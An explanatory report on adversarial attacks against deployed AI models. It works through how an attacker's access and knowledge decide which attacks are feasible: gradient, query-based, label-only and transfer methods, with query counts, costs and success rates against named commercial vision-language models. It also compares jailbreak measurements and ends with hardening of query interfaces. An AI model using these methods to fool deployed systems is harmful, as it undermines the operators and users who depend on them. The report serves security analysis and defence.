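# How access to model inputs and interfaces determines which adversarial attacks on deployed AI are feasible

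## What an attacker must be able to reach

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by exploiting the statistical way it learned its task. The best-known cases come from computer vision. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane, a classifier mistook stop signs for speed limit signs, and a recognition system misidentified people wearing glasses.

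Every such attack needs a route to the model. Somebody has to put on the glasses, fix a sticker to the sign or alter the image file. Laboratory researchers rarely have difficulty with this, because they usually have a copy of the model and can feed it any numerical input. An outsider attacking a deployed system, meaning one in regular use, has only the routes that its operator and surroundings leave open: a query interface, a data feed, a network link, a sensor, or text that the model will process. Which attacks are feasible depends on which of these routes the attacker can reach and what they can do through them.

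### The chain from the world to the decision

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early review of machine-learning security, describes a system's attack surface as a data pipeline. The system collects input from sensors or stored data and processes it digitally, the model computes an output, and another system or a person acts on that output. In one example, a car's camera captures an image, the model labels it "stop sign", and the car brakes. A finer division into seven links is more useful for questions of access, because different people can reach each link.

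| Link | In a car that recognises road signs | What an attacker could change there |
|---|---|---|
| World | The sign and its surroundings | The sign itself, for example with a sticker |
| Sensor | The camera | What the camera records, for example by shining light into it |
| Data link | The cable or network that carries the image | The image in transit |
| Preprocessing | Software that crops and rescales the image | The pixel values just before the model receives them |
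| Model | The trained network | Its parameters or its code |
| Output | The label "stop sign" and a confidence score | The label |
| Decision | The software that controls braking | The command to the brakes |

Some systems have a shorter chain. An image classifier in the cloud, for example, takes whatever file a customer uploads as its input and has no camera of its own.

The early links are usually the easiest to reach and the hardest to control precisely. Anyone on the pavement can touch a road sign, but a pattern on the sign has to survive distance, lighting, the lens and the rescaling software before it reaches the model. An intruder on the data link can set exact pixel values but has to break into the vehicle first. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compared digital adversarial images with the same kind of images after printing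 and scanning. Printing and scanning made the attacks less effective, raising the models' accuracy by 4 percentage points under APGD, an attack that uses full knowledge of the model, and by 39.6 points under Square Attack, which uses only the model's answers. These are two examples from one application, so the sizes may not carry over to road signs, but they suggest that how much a physical route weakens an attack depends on what the attacker knows.

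An attacker who can overwrite the model's output label or send the brake command directly has no reason to fool the model, and making the model resistant to perturbations offers no protection against them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, makes the same point about attacks on the execution channel, which may bypass the learned component.

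An attacker who fools the model may still achieve nothing. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) criticises much adversarial research for stopping at a changed classification, when an attack matters only if the whole system fails at its purpose. For example, braking software that combines several camera frames might discard one wrong label.

### What counts as an adversarial example

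The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They considered a classifier f that assigns one of k labels to an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. For a chosen wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. They succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

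Later work often fixes the size of the change in advance. An adversarial example is then an input x + η for which

f(x + η) ≠ y, with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here y is the correct label, η is the perturbation, ηᵢ is the change to the i-th input value, and ε is the largest change allowed to any single value. The bound roughly stands in for "a change that people would overlook". *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this version untargeted, since any wrong label will do, and calls an attack targeted if the output must be one particular label. A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one on the same input, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

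The definition assumes that the attacker can change every component of x, which is often false on a deployed system. Let S be the set of input values that the attacker can write. A realistic version of the definition adds the condition that ηᵢ = 0 for every i outside S. For an attacker who uses a sticker, S contains only the pixels the sticker covers. For an intruder who controls one of a car's four cameras, S contains only that camera's pixels.

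### Knowledge, read access and write access

Researchers use a threat model to state their assumptions about an attacker. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), these assumptions cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and without them a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it, and it takes two forms. Read access is the ability to observe part of the system, such as its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), confidence scores or decisions. Write access is the ability to change part of it, such as an input, a sensor reading or a message. An eavesdropper who records network traffic has only read access. Someone who puts a sticker where a car's camera will see it has write access to the scene, but may never learn how the car reacted.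 A person who downloads a published copy of the model has full knowledge of it, yet this doesn't give them access to the copy in a particular vehicle.

The usual terms for attacks mostly describe what the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to submit queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

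Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" in different ways. Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box even when the adversary has only some information about the model or its training data. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots, describes its black-box adversary partly by what it can do, such as moving objects or giving spoken commands. The survey adds a "system-level" adversary who can reach network links, credentials or the messages between robots. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "black-box" alone whether an attacker can access the camera feed.

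Asking about each item separately is more informative. *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment method, has separate questions on how easily an attacker can manipulate the deployed model's inputs digitally, how easily they can do so physically, whether they can observe the system's metrics, and how much they know about its design.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, holds that a compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker the model architecture, the training algorithm and query access. This is sound advice for testing a defence, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails when the secrets leak. But these assumptions do not give the attacker write access to a particular camera feed or vehicle network. Whether an attacker has that access depends on the deployment.

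### The six capabilities in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six attacker capabilities for predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). Attackers use several of these for poisoning, which corrupts the model during training. One kind of poisoning installs a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger pattern the attacker chose.

| Capability | What the attacker does | Attacks it enables |
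|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserts or modifies training samples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model control | Changes the model's parameters, for example through malicious updates when many parties train one model | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Alters inputs to the trained model | Evasion attacks; setting off a backdoor |
| Label limit | Works with or without control over the labels of training samples | Ordinary poisoning with that control, "clean-label" poisoning without it |
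| Source code control | Modifies the learning algorithm or a software library it uses | Backdoor poisoning |
| Query access | Submits inputs and receives labels or confidence scores | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, many privacy attacks |

NIST lists the label limit among the attacker's capabilities, although it is a restriction, because it separates two kinds of poisoning. "Testing data" covers whatever the model processes after training, including a live camera image.

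Query access lets an attacker write their own inputs and read the model's answers. With enough queries, they can search for an adversarial example, slow the service down with inputs that take a lot of computation (an energy-latency attack), or extract information about the model and its training data. They cannot alter anyone else's input. This limit doesn't hinder someone trying to get a forbidden image past an upload filter, because the image is their own input. Someone who wants a stranger's car to misread a sign can query a similar model to help design the perturbation, but they still need a way to deliver it.

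This report covers attacks on models already deployed, so query access and control of testing data matter most. Evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model, are the central case. Poisoning requires access at an earlier stage, to the people and suppliers who produce the model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

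### A linear model with three inputs

A very small model is enough to show how write access decides the outcome. Suppose that a model computes

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃

and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. For the input (1, 2, 0.4) the score is 2 − 2 + 1.2 = 1.2, so the answer is "yes". The attacker wants a "no", knows the weights, and may change each value they can write by at most 0.3.

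The sign of each weight determines whether raising or lowering the value reduces the score. Lowering x₁ by 0.3 reduces the score by 0.6. Raising x₂ by 0.3 reduces it by 0.3, because its weight is negative. Lowering x₃ by 0.3 reduces it by 0.9. An attacker with write access to all three values submits (0.7, 2.3, 0.1), and the score becomes 1.4 − 2.3 + 0.3 = −0.6.

| Values the attacker can write | Largest reduction | Resulting score | Answer flips? |
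|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 1.8 | −0.6 | Yes |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1.5 | −0.3 | Yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1.2 | 0 | No, exactly on the boundary |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.9 | 0.3 | No |
| x₃ | 0.9 | 0.3 | No |

The general rule, for an input with a positive score, is that the attack succeeds when

ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over the writable inputs) > score,

that is, when the allowed change times the sum of the absolute weights of the writable inputs exceeds the score. Taking x₃ away from the attacker defeats the attack here, while taking x₂ away does not, although each measure removes one input of three. The protection is also conditional on ε. An attacker who can write only x₁ and x₂ succeeds as soon as the allowed change exceeds 0.4, since 1.2 divided by 3 is 0.4.

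The rule separates defences that restrict access from those that make the model more robust. Access restrictions shrink the set of inputs an attacker can change, or reduce ε if the system rejects implausible values. A robust model, one that adversarial perturbations rarely mislead, has smaller weights relative to its scores, so an attacker with the same write access achieves less.

Knowing the signs of the weights also matters in this example. An attacker who can write all three values but doesn't know the signs has eight combinations of up and down to choose from, each with the full change of 0.3, and only one flips the answer. Random noise is even less effective against models with many inputs, because its effects largely cancel. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, but their classifier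 still labelled 51% correctly. Perturbations computed for the classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough for images. If a linear model has n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each input stays tiny. In the paper's test, a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25. The attacker knew the weights and could change every pixel.

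An attacker who can change only some of the pixels must change each one more. The digit images have 784 pixels, so an attacker confined to a patch of 100 pixels with average weights would need a change per pixel nearly eight times as large to produce the same shift. A sticker can often make changes this large because it doesn't have to be faint. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, reports an attack in which a small visual patch reduced success by up to 100% across simulated tasks. The calculation is exact only for linear models like the one above, and deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave linearly enough for it to be a good guide, and the same method raised the error rate of one such network to 89.4%.

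### Why success rates from different settings do not compare

Studies usually summarise an attack by its success rate, but Gao and colleagues warn that these rates "cannot be directly compared across threat models or objectives". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the statistical reason in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A success rate estimates a probability that depends on the attacker's information, resources and constraints. Two studies that grant attackers different access therefore estimate different quantities, and larger samples will not make their rates comparable.

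Jailbreaks are prompts or settings that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. One study reported success rates of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the same model, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But the study generated only one response per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For Generation Exploitation, it generated 392, from eight samples under each of 49 settings, and judged the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of success on a single try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The methods also need different access. Greedy Coordinate Gradient computes its prompts from the model's internals, whereas Generation Exploitation needs an interface that lets the caller change the sampling settings.

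*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the number of attempts allowed for each of two attacks reversed their ranking. It recommends that researchers report such limits together with the attacker's access to the target model.

The same problem arises with image classifiers when an attacker without access to the target computes the perturbation on a different model. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial examples on one small network, which misclassified all of them. Five other models misclassified between 2.7% and 38.2% of the same images. Calling this attack "100% successful" makes little sense without stating which model the attacker had access to.

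An attacker with less knowledge can sometimes do better than a measured white-box attack. The best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as any attack made with less knowledge, because the attacker can ignore the extra information, but experiments measure particular attacks, which may not be the best. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to resist perturbations, then tested it on adversarial examples. Examples computed on the network itself produced an error rate of 17.9%, slightly lower than the 19.6% produced by examples carried over from an ordinary network. There is therefore no fixed reduction that converts a white-box rate into the rate an outsider would achieve.

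*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical experiments in which attacks on the visual input of surgical robots lowered their success rate by 61% on average. The study assumes the attacker has the control model's weights, which it justifies by the trend towards publishing such models, and it leaves the systematic study of attacks with restricted access to future work. The result is good evidence that the models are fragile, but much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to an operating theatre without the weights or access to the video feed.

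## What an attacker can learn from the model's answers

An attacker who can alter a model's input still has to find a change that will affect the output. Random changes rarely work, so the attacker needs information about how the output responds to the input, and their read access determines how they can get it. Someone with the weights can calculate an effective change directly. Someone who sees confidence scores or labels can search for one by submitting queries. Someone who sees no answers has to compute the change on another model and hope it also works on the target.

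### With the weights

A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a model with weights θ is from the correct label y for an input x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker adjusts the input to increase it. To choose these adjustments, the attacker can use the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient in a single backward pass through the network, however many values the input has.

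The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of the entries:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Every input value moves by the full ε, either up or down. In the linear model with three inputs, the gradient of the score is the list of weights (2, −1, 3), so the method gives the same perturbation as the calculation for that model. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 0.1, one network mislabelled 87.15% of the perturbed images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

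A single step works best if the gradient stays the same over the whole distance, which is only roughly true of deep networks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

If any value has moved more than ε from the original image, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the label they want instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

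Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence is experimental, from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so it isn't a proof, but it makes PGD a sensible benchmark for attackers who know the weights. Several attacks that need only queries attempt much the same procedure with an estimated gradient.

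### With confidence scores

If a service returns a confidence score with each label, the attacker can measure the gradient from outside. Let f(x) be the score of the label that interests them. They raise one input value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a vector that changes only the i-th value. In the three-input example, moving x₁ up and down by 0.01 gives scores of 1.22 and 1.18. The difference of 0.04, divided by 0.02, is the weight 2. Six queries reveal all three weights.

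This finite-difference method needs far too many queries to be practical for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, two for each value. At 1,000 queries a day, that is about 301 days, and an attack with 20 steps would take more than 16 years. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that images of 299 by 299 pixels require 536,406 queries per gradient.

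Their own attack changes all the pixels at once. It draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, each with a random number for every input value, and estimates the gradient as

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ,

where σ is a small step size. Each pair of queries gives the slope of the score along one direction, and the estimate adds up the directions weighted by their slopes. With 50 directions, a step costs 100 queries whatever the size of the image. The attacker then uses g in place of the true gradient in PGD.

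Using fewer queries makes the gradient estimate less accurate, as the three-input model shows. Suppose the attacker tries only the direction (1, 1, −1), which takes two queries instead of six. The slope along it is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so the estimate is −2 × (1, 1, −1) = (−2, −2, 2). The true gradient is (2, −1, 3), so the estimate has the wrong sign for x₁. If the attacker uses this estimate to change each value by 0.3, the score falls from 1.2 to 0.6. With the true gradient, the same size of change would have lowered the score three times as much, to −0.6, and flipped the answer.

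The gradient estimate is much less accurate when the model has many inputs. Fifty random directions cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions, so the estimate is typically almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The cosine between the two is about √(50/150,528), or 0.018. A small step along the estimate therefore changes the score by only about 1.8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient.

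The attack still works because the useful part of each step accumulates while the random errors partly cancel. If the gradient stayed constant, 5,775 directions (11,550 queries) on an image of 299 by 299 pixels would give a combined estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to the true gradient. That is a poor estimate, but networks are often so sensitive that it is enough. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the method worked better on some networks than others, probably because the estimates become unstable where a network's output does not change smoothly.

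Ilyas and colleagues tested three levels of read access on a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen label for its image, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 1,000 images for the first two levels and 100 for the last.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Time at 1,000 queries a day |
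|---|---|---|---|
| The score of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | 12 days |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 days |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | 7.4 years |

In the first row, the median attack used about 2% of the queries that a single finite-difference gradient would need. Success rates fall only slightly from the top of the table to the bottom, while the median number of queries rises more than 200-fold. The attacks were allowed very large query budgets (up to a million in the first row), so the success rates show what a patient attacker could eventually do. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries would have failed on more than half of the images even with every score visible.

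The limit on an attack can be money rather than time. According to the paper, a commercial image filter then cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $28 if the model returned all scores, $119 if it returned only the top score and $6,480 if it returned only labels.

When a service returns only its top label and score, the attacker at first has nothing to measure, because the label they want doesn't appear. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with an image that already has the wanted label. Their attack moves it towards the original image in small stages, adjusting it after each one so that the label stays in the results. They used this method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a varying number of labels. With ε = 0.1, the service labelled a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. This demonstration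 used one picture, so it doesn't give a success rate for the service.

### With labels only

A label carries much less information than a score, because small changes to an image usually don't change its label. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues builds a substitute for the score by adding random noise to the image many times and recording how often the model still returns the label the attacker wants. Each substitute score therefore takes many queries, which explains much of the increase to 2.7 million queries.

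*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that needs fewer queries. It works at the decision boundary, where the label changes and a single answer is most informative. The attack starts from an image that the model already labels as the attacker wants, however different it looks from the original, and repeats three operations.

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker mixes the current image with the original and checks the label. If the label is still the wanted one, they add more of the original, and otherwise less. Each query halves the remaining interval. At the precision the paper uses for Euclidean distance, this takes about 26 queries on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.
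2. **Estimate a direction.** The attacker adds B small random changes to the boundary image and records φ = +1 where the wanted label remains and φ = −1 where it doesn't. The average (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b, where δ is the size of the changes and u_b their directions, points approximately away from the boundary, into the region with the wanted label. B starts at 100 and grows as the attack proceeds.
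3. **Take a step.** The attacker moves in that direction, halving the step until the label is the wanted one, and then returns to the first operation.

Each round usually produces an image closer to the original. The formula in the second operation resembles the random-direction estimate, but uses a plus or minus sign instead of a difference between scores. It works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every φ would be the same and the attacker would learn nothing about direction.

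Chen and colleagues measured how close the attack's altered images came to the originals with a given number of queries. The table gives their results for 100 ImageNet photographs and a 50-layer network. Each figure is the median of the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Queries | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
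| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

The attacker's goal matters more here than a twentyfold increase in queries. An untargeted attack, which only needs an upload filter to miss an image, gets the change to the image down to near ε = 0.05 after about 1,000 queries, while an attack that needs a particular label is still well above that after 20,000. With an earlier label-only method, the untargeted attack left a change of 0.262 after 1,000 queries. A targeted attack with full access to a network's weights, which the paper cites for comparison, reached about 0.01.

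Later work has concentrated on attacks with small query budgets. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) introduces an attack that uses the edges in an image to make faster progress at the start. With fewer than 1,000 queries, it outperformed HopSkipJump and several newer methods on four ImageNet networks. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026) is among the latest proposals for targeted attacks that use only the model's labels.

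These comparisons show that a label-only attack now needs fewer queries than the 2019 counts suggest. However, they rank attacks against each other and do not measure how often an outsider would succeed against a given service. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for instance, counts an attack as a failure if it finds no valid example within its query budget. A service that limits queries or detects long series of similar images can impose a lower budget than the experiment did.

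### With no answers

An attacker who gets no answers from the target can still compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and use it on the target. The surrogate may be a public model or one the attacker trained. Because the attacker knows the surrogate's weights, they can run PGD on it without querying the target. Ilyas and colleagues also describe earlier attacks in which researchers trained a surrogate on a commercial service's answers, but this requires query access.

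Transfer is less reliable than a direct attack because part of the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. Targeted attacks are even harder to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Liu and colleagues in which only 18% of the targeted examples worked on a commercial classifier, even though Liu's team had computed them on several models together.

The results are now much better for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models usually begin with an encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers called features, and many of them use encoders from a few well-known public families. An attacker can therefore compute a perturbation that gives one picture the features of another. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues,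 2026), the attacker solves

minimise Σₘ Dₘ( fₘ(x + η), fₘ(x_target) ), with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where fₘ is the m-th surrogate encoder and Dₘ measures how far apart the two sets of features are. Using five surrogates favours changes that affect all of them. The attack also computes gradients on copies of the image with altered brightness and colour, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of any one encoder. In a smaller test on six commercial models, leaving out these copies reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

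In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried the attack on five commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of images and ε = 16/255. They asked each model to describe the altered image and the target image, and another model, GPT-4o, rated how similar the two descriptions were. They counted the attack as a success if the rating was at least 0.5.

| Target model | Best earlier attack in the test | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
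|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The team chose some of the attack's settings by comparing results on six older commercial models, so its development relied partly on models' answers. The five models in the table were not among those six, so these figures are better evidence of how the attack performs on an unfamiliar target. But both sets of models come from the same three companies, and the encoders may have changed little between versions.

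The success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the attack, reports a 37.2% success rate on GPT-4o at one demanding similarity threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the rate fell to 11.2% on GPT-4o and was 0.7% on Claude 3.5. An attacker who wants a model to mention a dog may accept a loose match, but one who needs an exact description will fail much more often.

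An attack that succeeds on one generation of models may not succeed on the next. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Jia and colleagues tested the same method on GPT-5.5 and measured 28.5%. The test conditions may also have differed, so the drop does not measure how much the models improved. Commercial models appear to be harder to attack than open ones. Jia and colleagues found an average success rate of 75.0% on six commercial models, compared with 86.3% on six open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the weaker transfer to commercial models to a larger gap between surrogate and target.

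Even a single answer helps an attacker who relies on transfer, because they can check the result before using it. If a perturbed image has a 61% chance of working and the attacker prepares three, at least one will work about 94% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent, but the attacker needs the model's answers to tell which one to use. In practice the gain is probably smaller, since some images are harder to disguise than others.

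### When the attacker doesn't know the training data or the labels

Experiments on transfer often give the attacker a hidden advantage by training the surrogate on the same images and set of labels as the target. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) removes this advantage. Its attacker can send altered inputs but sees no response, does not know the training data or the exact labels, and has one chance, because a failed attack would alert the defender. One example is a hospital model that estimates pain from facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the model but could not query it, and could only guess at its pain categories.

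The study trained pairs of models on four image datasets, giving each model half of the classes and half of the training data. It varied how many classes the two models shared and how much of the data for those classes they shared. The attacker ran untargeted PGD on the surrogate with ε = 0.3, and the study measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy. One would expect more overlap to make attacks work better, which would make both correlations in the table positive.

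| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Two of the eight correlations are negative. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar images, yet the sign of the correlation differs between them for both kinds of overlap. The authors have no explanation for this. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, results also varied more between runs when the models shared few classes. An attacker with only one attempt therefore cannot infer their odds of success from how much they know about the target's data, and a defender cannot assume that an unusual set of labels offers protection.

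Richards and colleagues then changed the attack to make it more predictable. At every step, their "masked" version of PGD hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, repeats this 100 times and averages the resulting perturbations. This prevents the attack from relying on an easy confusion between classes the target may not have, such as two dog breeds. With this change, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on Mini-ImageNet, and more shared data consistently led to more success. An attacker can simulate the worst case, with few shared classes and no shared data, to estimate a lower bound on their success rate. The estimate depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real target, which the attacker can't check.

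Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust, sometimes had the opposite effect in this study. When Richards and colleagues hardened both the target and the surrogate this way, the target's accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 percentage points lower than without hardening, and the harm was generally greater when the models shared fewer classes. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against transfer attacks. Richards and colleagues used a fast one-step form of the training, so a more thorough form might not have this effect. Their result is a reason to test a hardened model with surrogates trained on different classes.

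Some of the conditions were unrealistically easy for the attacker and others unrealistically hard. The surrogate always had the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker. The models were small and each was trained on only half of the data, and ε = 0.3 is nearly five times the limit that Jia and colleagues used. Jia's team also knew little about their targets' training data, yet succeeded on most images, probably because general-purpose vision-language models learn similar features from similar collections of images. A hospital's model, however, may use categories that no public model has. If so, keeping training data secret would protect a specialised model better than a general one.

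### Models whose answers stay hidden

Many models never show their output to the people whose data they process. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls such systems "invisible". Its examples include Facebook's spam defences and a system that monitors a company's network. Ordinary users affect the input by their actions, but may not know whether, when or why the system reacted. Any feedback they receive may come late or reflect what other systems did as well.

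An attacker who cannot see the model's answers cannot complete even the first step of a query attack. The finite-difference and random-direction formulas need pairs of scores, and HopSkipJump needs a label for every point it tries. Submitting more inputs does not supply these values. If the weights are also secret, the attacker can only use transfer attacks and cannot check whether they worked.

Delay alone is a serious obstacle, because each step of a query attack depends on the answers to the previous one. At 100 queries a step, an attack with 11,550 queries has about 115 steps. If answers take a day to arrive, that is nearly four months, even if the attacker can submit each batch of 100 at once. Apruzzese and colleagues note that some machine-learning systems need constant updates, so the decision boundary the attacker is probing may change in the meantime.

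An attacker needs more queries when the visible outcome doesn't always match the model's verdict. Suppose a spammer can see only whether a post disappears, and a human moderator or another filter reverses the model's verdict in 40% of cases. The useful part of HopSkipJump's average then shrinks to a fifth of its size (1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2), while the random error stays about the same. The spammer therefore needs about 25 times as many queries to estimate a direction as accurately as they could from the model's own verdicts.

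Even when a model's output screen is hidden, an attacker can learn from what the system visibly does. A face-recognition gate shows whether it accepted a face by opening or staying shut, and a car that brakes for a sign shows a bystander roughly what its model detected. These visible actions amount to label-only access, although each query takes much longer than a call to an online service. An attacker who can buy the same product has a better option, which is to test inputs on their own copy, where nobody counts the queries, and then use the successful ones on the system they want to fool.

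## Restricting what a query interface accepts and reveals

When a model runs only on its operator's servers, an attacker has no private copy to practise on and must send every query through an interface the operator controls. The operator can refuse a query, charge for it, answer it in less detail or notice that it belongs to a series. Security engineers call such restrictions interface hardening. The table compares six of them.

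| Measure | Attacks it removes | Attacks it only makes dearer | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Query attacks by people who can't get an account | Query attacks by people who can buy or fake accounts | Paperwork, less privacy, refusal for some |
| Rate limits | Query attacks that can't finish before the attacker's deadline | All other query attacks | Waiting, for anyone with a lot of data |
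| Price | None | All query attacks, in proportion to their queries | The same price per query |
| Labels instead of scores | Attacks that measure gradients from scores | Attacks that can switch to labels | No way to tell a confident answer from a doubtful one |
| Detection of similar queries | Standard query attacks | Attacks that adapt to the detector | Rejected queries for people whose images are naturally alike |
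| Regular replacement of the model | Query attacks too slow to finish between versions | Faster query attacks | Repeated testing of software that relies on the model |

A transfer attack computed on a public surrogate model avoids nearly all of these restrictions, because the attacker submits only the finished image and therefore needs just one permitted query.

### Accounts, limits and prices

Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries and a service allows each account 100 a day. The attack takes 100 days with one account and one day with 100 accounts. In general,

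days = Q / (R × A),

where Q is the number of queries the attack needs, R is the daily limit per account and A is the number of accounts.

The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard accounts are to obtain. If fake accounts cost $1 each, an attacker who wants to finish in a day pays $100 for them. If every account requires a verified company and costs $1,000 to fake, the attacker pays $100,000. (Both prices are hypothetical.) Cutting the limit to 10 queries a day would multiply either total by ten, but it would also prevent a small shop from checking 50 product photographs a day.

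A hospital that gives accounts only to its own staff can prevent outsiders from running query attacks. A public service can't be that selective, though it can ask for a phone number, a payment card or a company registration. Each of these makes fake accounts more expensive, but also turns away some honest customers and makes the rest hand over personal data.

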